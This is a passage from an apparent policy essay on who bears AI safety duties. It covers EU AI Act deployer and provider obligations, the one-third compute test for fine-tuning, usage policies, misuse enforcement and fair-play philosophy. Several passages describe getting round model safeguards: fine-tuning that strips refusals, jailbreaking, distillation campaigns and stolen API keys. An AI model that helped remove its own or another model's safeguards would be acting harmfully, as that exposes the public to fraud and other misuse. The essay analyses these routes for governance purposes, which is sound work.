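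Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the companies that supply its model and other components. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Companies that publish free, open-source components other than general-purpose models are exempt. An organisation that only deploys the finished system is not a party to this agreement and has to rely on the instructions for use.

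### What model providers must disclose

For ordinary systems like the Dublin clinic's assistant, the most useful right to information comes from Article 53. It requires companies that supply general-purpose models to give those who build systems on them enough documentation to understand what the models can and can't do. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the contents, which include the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, technical specifications, integration instructions, and information about the training data.

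The provider has to keep this documentation up to date, which would have helped somewhat at the clinic whose provider replaced the model without telling anyone. But Article 53 doesn't require the provider to warn the clinic in advance, so the clinic could still have had no time to retest its handover rule before the new version started answering patients.

The duty to provide documentation also extends only one step down the supply chain. If a software firm builds the assistant and sells it to a clinic, the model's provider owes the documentation to the firm. For a high-risk system, the firm must then give the clinic instructions for use. For an ordinary booking assistant, Article 53 doesn't oblige the firm to pass anything on, so the clinic should ask for the documentation in its contract. Free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty unless they are classed as posing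 systemic risk, the large-scale risk that the Act associates with the most capable models.

The Commission has been able to fine model providers since 2 August 2026, while national authorities supervise most deployers. Even when one company makes both the model and the system built on it, the Commission's AI Office supervises that company and a national authority supervises a clinic that uses the system. If the company and the clinic both contributed to a failure, two regulators could have to investigate it.

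### Fine-tuning and the one-third test

A clinic that fine-tunes a model could become the provider of a new model, with its own duties under Article 53. The Act does not specify when this happens, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) limit it to modifications that significantly change a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. They give an indicative test based on training compute (the number of calculations used in training, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP). A modification meets the test if it uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

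Very few deployers will get near it. A common estimate of training compute is six times the model's parameter count times the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. Suppose a provider trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, and the clinic fine-tunes it on 100 million tokens of old, anonymised conversations.

- Original training: 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP
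- One-third threshold: 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- The clinic's fine-tuning: 6 × 70 billion × 100 million = 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

The clinic would have to use 50,000 times as much compute to reach the threshold. If a company can't find out or estimate the compute used to train the original model, the guidelines set a fixed threshold instead, about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for any other. The clinic is far below both. Even a company that exceeds the threshold has to document only its own modification.

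Some developers exclude the EU from the territory where others may use their models. If a company builds such a model into a product for the EU market anyway, the European Commission (2025) regards that company as the model's provider, however little it changed the model. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the provider's own service, the customer may not count as the modifier, since the provider still controls the weights. The Commission decides such cases individually.

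The compute test is a reasonable guide to how much a model's abilities have changed, but a poor guide to whether its safeguards still work. Even well-meant fine-tuning can weaken them, as Qi and others showed in 2023. A few hours of training, using a tiny fraction of the threshold compute, might undo refusals that took the provider months to build. The guidelines allow some flexibility here, because compute is only an indication and a significant change in systemic risk is itself a ground for treating someone as a provider. They are also not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But a company deciding today whether it must test its fine-tuned model will look at the one-third figure and conclude that it doesn't have to.

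### Who should deal with risky modifications?

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) considers what policymakers should do about this gap. It defines a downstream developer as anyone who modifies another company's model, either by fine-tuning it or by building software around it that extends its abilities. Such a developer can add risk by making the model more capable or by damaging its safeguards, deliberately or not. The paper weighs three options for policymakers.

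One option is to regulate downstream developers directly. A law could require them to test a modified model for new dangerous capabilities, or to report risks and incidents. This puts the duty on the developer that made the change. But these developers are numerous, ranging from individuals to multinationals, and they often know too little about the underlying model to test it well. Williams and colleagues would limit such a law to developers likely to raise risk to an unacceptable level.

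Another option is to make the original provider responsible for limiting what others can do to its model, for instance by restricting certain kinds of fine-tuning. Regulators would have far fewer companies to supervise. But a provider cannot foresee every modification, and one that fears a penalty may forbid harmless changes too. If a company got round the restrictions, the regulator might have no power over that company.

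The lightest option is to pass no new rules for downstream developers. Governments would instead clarify how tort law (the law of compensation for harm) applies to these developers, or publish voluntary guidance. This avoids burdening small companies, but it may do too little about the risks.

Williams and colleagues recommend that governments first issue voluntary guidance for both original and downstream developers, and that any rules for the original developers include duties to reduce the risks of modification. Policymakers should then watch the market and be ready to impose targeted duties on downstream developers that can still raise risk too much.

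Their order makes sense for models that customers use through the provider's service, where the provider can screen training data and test the result before anyone uses it. It works less well for open-weight models, which the provider can't control after release. Either the provider has to make the safeguards hard to remove before release, or the law has to apply to whoever removes them. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that releasing the weights may make modification riskier. Targeted downstream duties seem most likely to be needed for these models, but a regulator would also have the most trouble finding the people bound by them.

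### American states and South Korea

The best-known American state laws on AI safety impose no duties on deployers. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 apply to developers of frontier models and place their heaviest duties on the largest ones. California already requires published safety frameworks and protects whistleblowers, and New York will require frameworks from January 2027. The Illinois law takes effect the same month and will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

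Colorado passed a broader law covering deployers in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The 2024 act would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care, and it would have required annual impact assessments. The new law drops both requirements, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, but it does not bind deployers yet. It will apply to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) notes.

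The new law covers automated tools that materially influence "consequential decisions" about consumers. According to Mondaq's *What to Know About Colorado's Repeal and Replacement*, written shortly before the signing, a lender that uses such a tool to screen loan applications must tell applicants in advance. If it turns someone down, it must explain the decision, tell them how to get more information about the tool and the data behind it, and offer a meaningful human review on request. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The attorney general has until 1 January to adopt detailed disclosure rules, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*.

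Colorado also bars developers and deployers from using a contract to shift responsibility for discrimination claims, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). A software firm with more bargaining power than its customers therefore can't make them take responsibility for its own discrimination. The law now covers healthcare organisations, but its duties do not apply to federally supervised medical devices, according to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026).

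Several narrower state laws already bind deployers. Since 2025, California's AB 3030 has required clinics to include a disclaimer and explain how to reach a person when they use generative AI to write to patients about their health. The law exempts messages that a licensed professional has reviewed. It also doesn't cover appointment scheduling, so it wouldn't apply to the booking assistant unless the assistant started discussing the patient's health. In Illinois, an amendment to the Human Rights Act has since January 2026 required employers to tell people when they use AI in hiring and similar decisions, and prohibited uses that have a discriminatory effect.

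Texas comes closer to dealing with misuse. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, also in force since January 2026, forbids developing or deploying an AI system with the aim of encouraging self-harm, violence or crime. Because this rule requires intent, a clinic that carelessly let a fraudster take over its assistant would not have broken it.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is more general. It binds companies that develop AI and companies that use it to offer products or services to others. Both must tell users beforehand when a product relies on generative or "high-impact" AI. For high-impact AI, which includes some uses in healthcare, hiring and lending, they must also manage risks, arrange human oversight and keep records of their safety measures. The maximum fine for failing to notify users is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government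 promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A company that only uses an AI product in its own work generally counts as a user and has none of these duties, whereas the EU's Article 26 would bind it if the use were high-risk.

### Whom these duties protect

In Europe, Colorado and South Korea, the duties on deployers mainly protect the people affected by an AI system. The nurse who applies for a job benefits when the clinic oversees its ranking software, and the rejected borrower in Colorado benefits from an explanation. These people often can't go elsewhere, so the law protects them where the market might not. But explaining a loan refusal well doesn't help another lender's customers.

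Article 26 contributes to shared safety mainly through monitoring and reporting, which can benefit other deployers. Article 27 can also spread knowledge when a public body's findings reach the EU database. Both articles apply only to systems classed as high-risk, based on the harm they could do when performing their intended task. But a model can help a fraudster as much through a booking page as through hiring software, even though only the hiring software would normally be classed as high-risk.

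*Regulating AI Agents* found that the AI Act gives relatively little attention to malicious misuse, while the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models calls for extensive measures against it from their providers. Consistent with that finding, Article 26 does not directly require deployers of high-risk systems to prevent misuse, though they may have to do so indirectly. If the provider's instructions call for individual logins, the deployer has to use them, and the person overseeing the system may notice that someone is abusing it. Without such an instruction, a deployer could comply with Article 26 and still leave the system open to strangers.

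It makes sense to leave most protection against misuse to the model's provider where only the provider can supply it, as with refusal training. This also lowers the risk that a rule for deployers would backfire. It makes less sense for protections that only the deployer controls. The research company that shared its login for a model with looser safeguards would have exposed the public to harm, but if its use was not high-risk, the AI Act would have required little of it beyond some staff training.

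The EU's data protection law, which the AI Act leaves in place, covers part of the gap. It requires the Dublin clinic to keep patients' records secure whether or not its assistant is high-risk. If the assistant told a man the time of his wife's appointment without checking that he was entitled to know it, the clinic would probably have broken that law. People who received fraudulent messages written by the same assistant would have a weaker claim against the clinic, particularly if the fraudster had used none of its patients' data.

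Fine-tuning is the widest remaining gap. A deployer can remove a model's refusals with far less compute than the one-third test requires. If its own use is neither high-risk nor banned, the AI Act will usually not require it to test the modified model or restore the refusals. Any prohibition on removing them is likely to come from the provider's contract or the model's licence.

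## What do providers' contracts require of deployers?

OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to remove a model's safeguards. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) ban "circumventing our safeguards", and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans attempts to "intentionally bypass" them without permission. But a deployer that fine-tunes a model to write shorter letters, and weakens its refusals without noticing, hasn't intentionally bypassed anything. Contracts are therefore hard to apply to accidental damage, which the AI Act also mostly doesn't address.

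In other respects these contracts go further than the law. They bind customers in countries that have no AI statute, and many of their rules cover ordinary uses as well as high-risk ones. Providers can also change the terms quickly. According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), the company published new rules on 8 October to take effect on 12 November, which gave deployers 35 days to adjust. OpenAI announced changes on 21 October and gave deployers 30 days.

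### Two usage policies side by side

| | OpenAI, from 20 November 2026 | Anthropic, from 12 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses (examples) | Weapons, fraud, hacking, real-money gambling, political campaigning | Weapons, fraud, hacking, deceptive campaigns, sexually explicit content |
| Human review | Required for "high-stakes actions" in 12 areas | A "qualified person" must review advice and decisions about individuals in 11 areas |
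| Disclosure | No general rule for chatbots, but nobody may imply that the AI holds professional credentials | Public chatbots must disclose that they are AI; people must learn when AI helped to advise them or decide about them |
| Passing on access | Services that give others direct access to the models need approval | No resale through "unauthorized means" |
| Training other models on the outputs | Banned for substitutes for OpenAI's own models or services | Banned without permission |
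| Logs | OpenAI monitors use; deployers have no stated duty to keep logs | Anthropic monitors use; deployers have no stated duty to keep logs |
| Sanctions | Loss of access or "other penalties" | Warning, limits, suspension or termination |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's lists of banned uses agree most closely on uses that harm outsiders, such as weapons, fraud and hacking. They differ on others. Anthropic allows a town council candidate to draft an honest leaflet with Claude, but OpenAI bans all political campaigning. Using Claude to write erotic fiction would break Anthropic's rules, whereas OpenAI's rules on sexual content focus on minors, violence and lack of consent. Other customers gain little from a ban on campaign leaflets or erotic stories, so a contractual rule is not in itself evidence of a shared benefit.

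Anthropic's chatbot rule is stricter than the AI Act's because it has no exception for cases where it is obvious that people are talking to a machine. If the clinic builds its assistant on Claude, it has to show the notice at the start of each chat or in the product's interface.

Contract limits on testing could get in the way of safe deployment. OpenAI bans "unsolicited safety testing", and Anthropic requires permission for jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. If the clinic wants to know whether a stranger could talk the assistant into opening a patient's record, the obvious test is to have the receptionist pretend to be that stranger. OpenAI allows customers to evaluate its models, but it doesn't explain where ordinary evaluation ends and unsolicited safety testing begins. Neither company probably wants to stop the receptionist, but a cautious clinic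 would still ask first, and might skip the test if it were too busy to ask.

### Who has to check the machine's advice

Anthropic is more specific about human review. It requires the reviewer to have the training or experience to judge the answer, a licence where the law requires one, and the authority to change the result. The review has to happen before the advice reaches the person who might rely on it, or before anyone acts on the decision.

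If the clinic's hiring software runs on Claude, Anthropic's rules already require that a qualified person review its ranking of nurses and that applicants be told AI helped produce it. Article 26 of the AI Act won't impose similar duties until December 2027. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Usage Policy update* limited the high-risk requirements to consumer-facing uses and excluded dealings between businesses, but Anthropic has since extended them to anyone who uses the model for high-risk advice or decisions.

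The booking assistant may need a reviewer too. Anthropic's list does not include offering available appointments, but it does include interpreting a patient's symptoms to decide how urgent they are. Fixed rules that leave the model no judgement are exempt, so a clinic could send everyone who mentions chest pain to the nurse without a reviewer. If the model decides which chest pains can wait, a qualified person must check its answer before the patient gets it. The AI Act's high-risk list mentions emergency triage, so it would probably not cover this assistant.

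Reviewing 90 conversations a day at two minutes each would take the nurse three hours. Anthropic requires less review where the result wholly favours the person concerned. For example, an insurer may let Claude approve treatment that a doctor has ordered, but a person has to check a refusal or a partial approval.

Anthropic has added rules for machines that a model controls directly. If a hospital connected Claude to an infusion pump, a qualified person would have to be able to watch the pump and stop it at any time. The pump would have to enter a safe state if it lost its connection. Something other than the model would have to enforce the maximum dose, so the limit would still work if the model was wrong.

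OpenAI's general rule requires human review but doesn't specify the reviewer's qualifications. However, OpenAI requires a licensed professional to be involved when a product gives people tailored advice that needs a licence. If a receptionist approved every medical decision with one click, the review wouldn't serve the purpose of either company's rule, but the breach would be easier to prove under Anthropic's wording.

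Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's usage policy requires deployers to read their logs or report faults. Anthropic asks customers to notify it of harmful answers, and OpenAI provides a way to report misuse. A duty to send a short notice after a serious fault would add little work for deployers.

### How a provider finds a breach

OpenAI used to review applications before they reached the public. In November 2022 it stopped requiring developers to register them and switched to a mix of automated and manual monitoring. A deployer can now start without asking but risks losing access later. The November 2026 rules bring back prior approval for a few uses, including intelligence work and services that resell access to the models. A product that only has a model built into it, like the clinic's, does not need approval.

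Monitoring starts with software that looks for suspicious requests and patterns of account activity. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how the company then tries to link suspicious accounts to one organisation, because banning them one at a time often fails. The Chinese company Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers for training its own models, a practice called distillation. When Anthropic banned those accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group of accounts. Anthropic can also demand proof of identity when it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that don't provide it.

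Some leads on misuse come from outside the provider. OpenAI began investigating a Cambodian fraud ring after a tip from WhatsApp, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). The ring used ChatGPT to run investment, romance and gambling scams and to impersonate the police. OpenAI shared its findings with other companies and the authorities.

Deployers can make breaches easier to trace by attaching a code for the end user to each request. Suppose 5,000 people use a software firm's assistant, which sends the provider 30,000 requests a day. One user sends 60 requests, all for fake invoices. Without codes, the provider sees a single account with 0.2% suspicious requests and can suspend only the whole firm. With them, it can see that one person sent all 60 and ask the firm to block that person. By 2025 both OpenAI and Anthropic offered an optional field for such a code,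 and they advised deployers to send a scrambled identifier instead of a name. Adding the code takes the firm almost no work and may save its other 4,999 users from losing the service. It helps less against someone who spreads requests across several firms, because each firm will usually assign that person a different code.

A deployer must worry about its users' conduct because the provider can't practically hold most of them to the contract. Anthropic's policy covers the end users of other companies' products, but a patient who opens a clinic's chat has probably never read it. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Business Terms* dealt with this by making the customer responsible for its end users' activities. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* require companies that buy Claude for Work to tell their staff that the usage policy applies.

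A deployer can also lose control of its account. Anthropic describes criminals who stole companies' AI access keys from their software suppliers. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, and broke into a French retail chain. The criminals would have ignored any contract, so the company that owned the key was better placed to prevent this, by choosing careful suppliers and checking its bill for use it didn't recognise.

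### 11.4 million banned accounts

Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately* puts the figure for the previous half-year at 1.45 million, so the number grew almost eightfold.

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
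| Bans reversed | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 3.3% | 10.6% |

These totals don't measure how often deployers break the rules, because they include individuals as well as companies, and violations that range from fraud to using Claude in an unsupported country. They also don't show whether misuse increased or Anthropic got better at finding it. Organised groups can also inflate the count. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three Chinese laboratories.

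Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans on appeal in six months, and the number of mistaken bans could be higher, because most banned users didn't appeal. For a deployer, a mistaken ban can stop a whole product. Anthropic's commercial terms of June 2025 exclude liability for a customer's losses during a suspension, according to ConductAtlas' *Provision record*. If the clinic's assistant went offline on a Monday morning, the clinic would have to pay for extra staff to answer the phone.

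Enforcement has also pushed some violators towards services with weaker safeguards. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's Fable model but gave up after the model's safeguards interfered. Anthropic saw Zhipu's employees switch to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, expressly because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. However, Zhipu was after training data, and a criminal might behave differently.

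### Licences for downloaded models

All these enforcement methods depend on the model running where the provider can see it. Meta released Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, in July 2024 under a licence that bans uses such as fraud and weapons development. A company that passes the model on must include a copy of the licence. If a user breaks the terms, Meta can end the licence, and the user must then delete the model.

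But Meta can't see what people do with their copies of Llama. It receives no requests to screen and has no accounts to suspend. To enforce its licence, it would have to hear of a breach from someone else, identify the user and probably go to court. The threat of a lawsuit may deter a hospital chain that advertises a product built on Llama, because the chain has an address, money and a reputation. It is much less likely to deter a fraudster with a copy on a laptop. Many developers release open-weight models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which contains no list of banned uses.

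If the clinic rents an open-weight model that runs on a hosting company's servers, the host can set its own usage rules and close the clinic's account. This restores some control, but the original developer still has no direct way to intervene.

Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, creates a similar problem for closed models. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges in Alibaba's distillation campaign between May and July 2026. It warns that a copied model can gain dangerous abilities without inheriting Claude's safeguards. Anthropic's contract also doesn't bind people who use Alibaba's model. The ban on training with a provider's outputs therefore protects safety as well as the provider's business.

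Some of the material for such copies came through other companies' products. Anthropic found that SenseTime, another Chinese company, had bought conversations with Claude from data vendors. Third-party applications and routing services had recorded their users' conversations and sold them. These services and applications undermined both the provider's safeguards and their own users' privacy, which helps to explain why OpenAI now wants to approve resellers.

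### What the provider promises in return

Deployers receive fairly specific promises about the service but vague ones about safety. OpenAI's developer contract lets customers build its models into their own products, and OpenAI will email them if an update "materially reduces" what the service can do. The clinic whose new model version offered a patient with chest pain an appointment on Thursday might not get such an email, because the service could still book appointments and OpenAI might see no reduction to announce.

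OpenAI also protects business customers against some intellectual-property claims over a model's output, such as copyright claims. Under its *Service terms*, customers lose this protection if they or their end users disabled or ignored the relevant safety features. This gives deployers a private reason to keep safeguards on, much like the separate rewards that Olson thought large groups needed. But the protection does not cover injuries, which might worry a clinic most.

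OpenAI addresses the dangers of its most capable models in a separate document, the Preparedness Framework. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) examines the April 2025 version. It distinguishes provisions that only allow or encourage an action from those that request or demand one, and compares the framework's priorities with 24 categories of AI risk.

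Coggins and colleagues found that the framework included requests for some evaluation in only three of the 24 categories and required it in none. It focused mainly on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. An internal safety group could recommend safeguards, but OpenAI's chief executive could reject the recommendations or decide without the group. A board committee oversaw those decisions.

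They also concluded that the framework encouraged the release of models with a "medium" capability for severe harm, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This seems too strong, because the framework only permitted their release. OpenAI had removed the "low" and "medium" labels because they played no part in its safety work, which left such models without extra safeguards under the framework.

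Coggins and colleagues apply a strict standard. They stress that the framework is only a PDF, and by that test no voluntary document could guarantee anything. Their analysis is a better guide to what a deployer could rely on in April 2025 than to what OpenAI would do. The company later cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra without an outside order. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has also required the largest developers to follow the frameworks they publish. But the state enforces that duty, and a clinic could not use it to claim compensation.

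The clinic accepts detailed duties and may lose its service if it breaks them, while the provider doesn't commit to any particular refusal rate. This resembles the case in Laufer and colleagues' game where only the deployer has to meet a minimum safety level. A large bank might be able to negotiate minimum levels for both sides, but a small clinic will probably have to accept the standard terms.

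### Who should have the final say?

In *Final Authority in AI Governance*, Wang (2026) argues that a provider may limit what its models can do, because it knows their abilities and dangers best. But the deployer should decide whether a particular action goes ahead, because it knows the circumstances and has to answer for the result. Wang warns that a provider that also made this decision would have "authority without consequence".

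Suppose the clinic's assistant proposes sending a patient's records to a specialist. The provider can test whether the model tends to leak data, but it doesn't know whether this patient consented, whether the clinic has an agreement with the specialist, or whether a doctor has already refused the referral, all of which the clinic can find out. Wang wants deployers to use a control system that checks such an action in advance, records any approval and keeps proof of what happened, whichever company supplied the model.

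Wang is affiliated with a company, Ond Holdings, and uses the paper to promote a particular design for such a system. Wang judges the two approaches by six criteria, several of which suit that design, such as whether the controls work across different suppliers' software. Only one criterion, the ability to see dangers in the most capable models early, clearly favours the provider.

Wang also reads public guidance from the EU, the United States, Singapore, Japan and Canada as closer to shared responsibility than to control by providers. The guidance supports that reading, but sharing responsibility doesn't give deployers final authority. Under Article 26, for example, the clinic is responsible for following the provider's instructions.

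Providers can answer that they see misuse no single deployer could recognise. Anthropic discovered that some of the accounts in Alibaba's network also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, a connection no firm could have made from its own logs alone. But a provider's view is also limited. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that such activity seldom stays on one platform and sometimes involves several companies' models. This is a reason for providers to share what they know, but it only weakly supports letting one of them judge every referral at a clinic.

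Current contracts already divide much of the work as Wang recommends. Anthropic requires a qualified reviewer for medical advice, but the clinic chooses the reviewer, who decides what the patient hears. The harder cases arise when a deployer wants to do something that the provider forbids. For example, an insurer might want Claude to refuse small claims without human review, and be willing to accept the occasional lawsuit. Anthropic's terms prohibit this. If a wrongly refused customer gives up instead of suing, the customer bears the loss and the insurer saves money. Wang's reasoning therefore supports the insurer less than it might seem to, even though the insurer makes the decision and takes the legal risk. The argument for the deployer's authority is strongest when the deployer bears the losses from its mistakes, and much weaker when those losses fall on people who can't make it compensate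 them.

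## Does benefiting from shared safety create a duty to comply?

A clinic that reads every fault warning from its provider but never reports a fault breaks neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's usage policy, and probably breaks no law. Many people would still say it is behaving badly, because other customers did the work behind those warnings. Philosophers have tried to justify that reaction with the fair-play principle, the claim that those who benefit from others' cooperative sacrifices owe a fair share in return. Most wanted to explain why citizens should obey the law, and they disagree about whom the principle binds.

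### Hart's rule and Rawls's conditions

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the first concise statement of such a duty in 1955. He argued that when people run a joint enterprise by rules that limit what each may do, those who have kept the rules have a right to the same restraint from anyone who has benefited from theirs. Hart called this "mutuality of restrictions". Those who benefit owe the duty to the other participants, even if officials enforce the rules.

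*The Principle of Fair Play* (Simmons 1979) sets out the conditions that John Rawls added in 1964. The scheme must be just and must benefit its members. Each member must have to give something up to cooperate, and it must be possible to enjoy the benefits without contributing. Rawls also thought that the scheme would work only if nearly everyone cooperated, and that only people who had accepted its benefits had a duty to do so.

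Simmons thought people can have a duty to comply even when a shared benefit doesn't depend on nearly everyone cooperating. Suppose a town keeps up its water pressure by forbidding residents to water their lawns in the evening, though the pressure would hold even if half of them did. A resident who waters anyway does no damage but still takes advantage of the neighbours. By the same reasoning, a clinic can't excuse its failure to report by saying that the provider already has enough reports.

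Simmons also questioned whether people in a scheme owe anything only if the whole scheme is just. He preferred that each person owe a share of the burdens in proportion to their share of the benefits.

### A loudspeaker and a well

In 1974 Robert Nozick attacked the principle with a story about a neighbourhood that finds a public address system. The neighbours assign each adult one day a year to play records, read the news and tell stories. You have sometimes opened your window to listen, and after 138 days your turn comes. Nozick thought that you surely don't have to take it, since you might prefer no broadcasts at all to hearing them for 364 days and giving up a day of your own. He added that nobody may simply give people benefits and then demand payment. If he was right, AI companies couldn't place other firms under an obligation by protecting them unasked.

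Simmons replied that Nozick had overlooked the difference between accepting a benefit and merely receiving one. If a mad doctor kidnaps a man and injects him with a drug that makes him cleverer, the man has received a benefit, but nobody would say he accepted it. To accept a benefit, a person must either try to get it and succeed, or take it willingly and knowingly.

Accepting benefits from a scheme can oblige people to contribute to it even if they never agreed to it. In Simmons's example, a neighbourhood votes to dig a well. Jones votes against it, swears he'll have nothing to do with it and pays nothing. Once the well is working, he takes water home from it every night. Jones hasn't consented to the scheme, but he owes a share of its costs because he went out of his way to use it.

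In Simmons's terms, the well's water is "readily available" because people can easily do without it, as they can a police watch on their house while they're away. He calls a benefit "open" if people can avoid it only with considerable inconvenience, as with police patrols. A repaired model is readily available to a clinic that rents it, but a drop in fraudulent messages is open to everyone with an email address.

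Simmons thought that people could accept open benefits but often don't, because they would have to know that the benefits came from other people's cooperation and believe them worth the burden of contributing. His example is Willie, a tenant who enjoys his tidy neighbourhood but would rather let it become untidy than spend his weekends on yard work. Sam, a salesman who works there eight hours a day, enjoys the tidiness just as much, and it would be absurd to expect him to help with the yard work. Simmons concluded that Willie has no duty to help either, though many people would call him a free rider.

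### Goods that nobody can do without

Nozick's story is persuasive partly because nobody needs a loudspeaker. Klosko (1987), in *Presumptive Benefit, Fairness, and Political Obligation*, instead imagined a small territory whose neighbours have announced that they will massacre its people. The inhabitants introduce compulsory military service. One man would rather go about his business, and he'll be safe whether he serves or not. Klosko thought it obvious that the man has a duty to serve, although he never accepted the protection. Arneson (2011) makes the same point about residents who guard the borders of their valley. A resident can't choose whether to be safe from bandits, so it makes little sense to ask whether he chose to be.

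Klosko set three conditions for a duty to support a scheme whose benefits people can't refuse:

- The benefits are worth the effort of providing them.
- They are "presumptively beneficial", meaning that anyone can be presumed to want them because an acceptable life depends on them.
- The scheme distributes its benefits and burdens fairly.

In 1987 Klosko judged the first condition for the community as a whole and required that the benefits obviously outweigh the burdens, so the duty ends when the burdens come close to the benefits. The duty also fails when the scheme is unlikely to work. "Hopeless causes require volunteers," Klosko wrote. At the Alamo in 1836, for example, a powerful Mexican army surrounded the defenders, and their commander let anyone who wished to leave do so.

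Fair burdens don't have to be equal. Some soldiers die while others have pleasant postings, but Klosko accepts this if the army had good reasons for the different tasks and assigned them fairly.

### Cakes instead of cleaning

Even if beneficiaries owe something, they may not have to do what the rules prescribe. Jiafeng Zhu describes a runner, John, whose neighbours clean the local walkways every Saturday. John refuses to join them, but each week he bakes them cakes, which they enjoy. Zhu concludes that fair play can require people to give something back without requiring them to follow the scheme's rules. Brown (2023) defends a similar view but starts from a harder case. Miguel jogs at night in a park that a neighbourhood watch keeps safe, and he never takes a turn on patrol. Because the watch has thousands of volunteers, he adds little to anyone's burden, and it is hard to say what he does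 wrong.

This freedom would matter to deployers. A clinic might keep its logs to itself and give money to a research charity instead.

Klosko (2025), in *Fair Play and Discretionary Response*, replies that the freedom depends on the scheme. His example is Clara, whose neighbours spend a weekend trimming the trees on their streets. Clara likes the result, and they tell her to repay them by painting the firehouse red. Klosko's benefit condition requires the trimmed trees to benefit Clara at least as much as the painting would burden her. This compares benefit and burden for the person who has to contribute, rather than for the whole community as in 1987. His proportionality condition requires her effort to be roughly proportional to theirs. The demand could meet both conditions and still be unfair, because the neighbours chose work they liked and gave Clara no say in hers.

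Somebody has to decide whether a substitute is good enough, and people tend to overrate their own efforts. If a guest at a potluck supper offers to play the cello instead of bringing a dish, Klosko lets the organisers decide, because a guest who dislikes their answer can stay at home. Public radio can't exclude listeners, but listeners can live without it. If a station asks for $10 a month, a listener who thinks it is worth less may give less, even if everybody doing so would close the station.

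National defence is different. Alicia turns 18, owes two years of military service, and proposes to make documentaries about the army instead. Klosko rejects this because she would have to allow everyone else the same choice, and an army needs people in particular places year after year. If the army needs only half of those eligible, a lottery should decide who is excused, rather than Alicia herself.

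Alicia and the army may both be biased, so Klosko would settle such disputes by democratic vote. He claims only that a vote treats people as equals, not that the majority is more likely to be right. The duty to follow the result can lapse if the procedure is unjust or the scheme doesn't deliver its benefits.

Tosi (2018), in *Rethinking the Principle of Fair Play*, allows much less freedom. Someone who has signed a contract can't substitute something else of equal value, and Tosi thinks a scheme's rules determine what its members owe in the same way, so John would have to pick up a broom. The comparison is convincing for someone who knew the rules before taking the benefit, but less so for someone who couldn't avoid the benefit, since a contract's terms bind people because they agreed to them. Klosko's version suits AI safety better, because the shared measures range from protection against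 catastrophe to repairs that save a clinic $500.

### A clinic that pays for its model

Finley (2021), in *The Principle of Fairness and Natural Duties*, argues that the fair-play principle applies to corporations as well as people. *AI exemplifies the ‘free rider’ problem*, published by Clemson News, applies the ethics of free riding to AI in general. Neither discusses what deployers owe, so the verdicts below on four kinds of company are inferences from the philosophers' tests, and the philosophers might disagree with these verdicts.

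A clinic that rents a closed model has clearly accepted its benefits, since it opened an account and could cancel at any time. It is less clear that the clinic belongs to a cooperative scheme. The provider trains the model to refuse and repairs its faults as part of a service it sells for profit, and the clinic pays for that service. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* (2007) quotes Simmons's similar doubt about states, whose benefits people commonly regard as "purchased (with taxes) from a central authority". The clinic has even more reason to see itself as a buyer, because it gets a monthly invoice.

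Payment may settle what the clinic owes the provider, but it gives nothing back to the other customers. Tosi describes a train system without ticket barriers, where a passenger can owe the fare to the company by consent and to the other passengers by fair play. Tosi also mentions the rule of keeping one's clothes on, which still applies to passengers who have bought a ticket. Similarly, other deployers spend staff time on fault reports, which improve the clinic's model, and keep their logins secure. If one research company's shared login led the provider to tighten verified access for everybody, the careful companies would lose out too.

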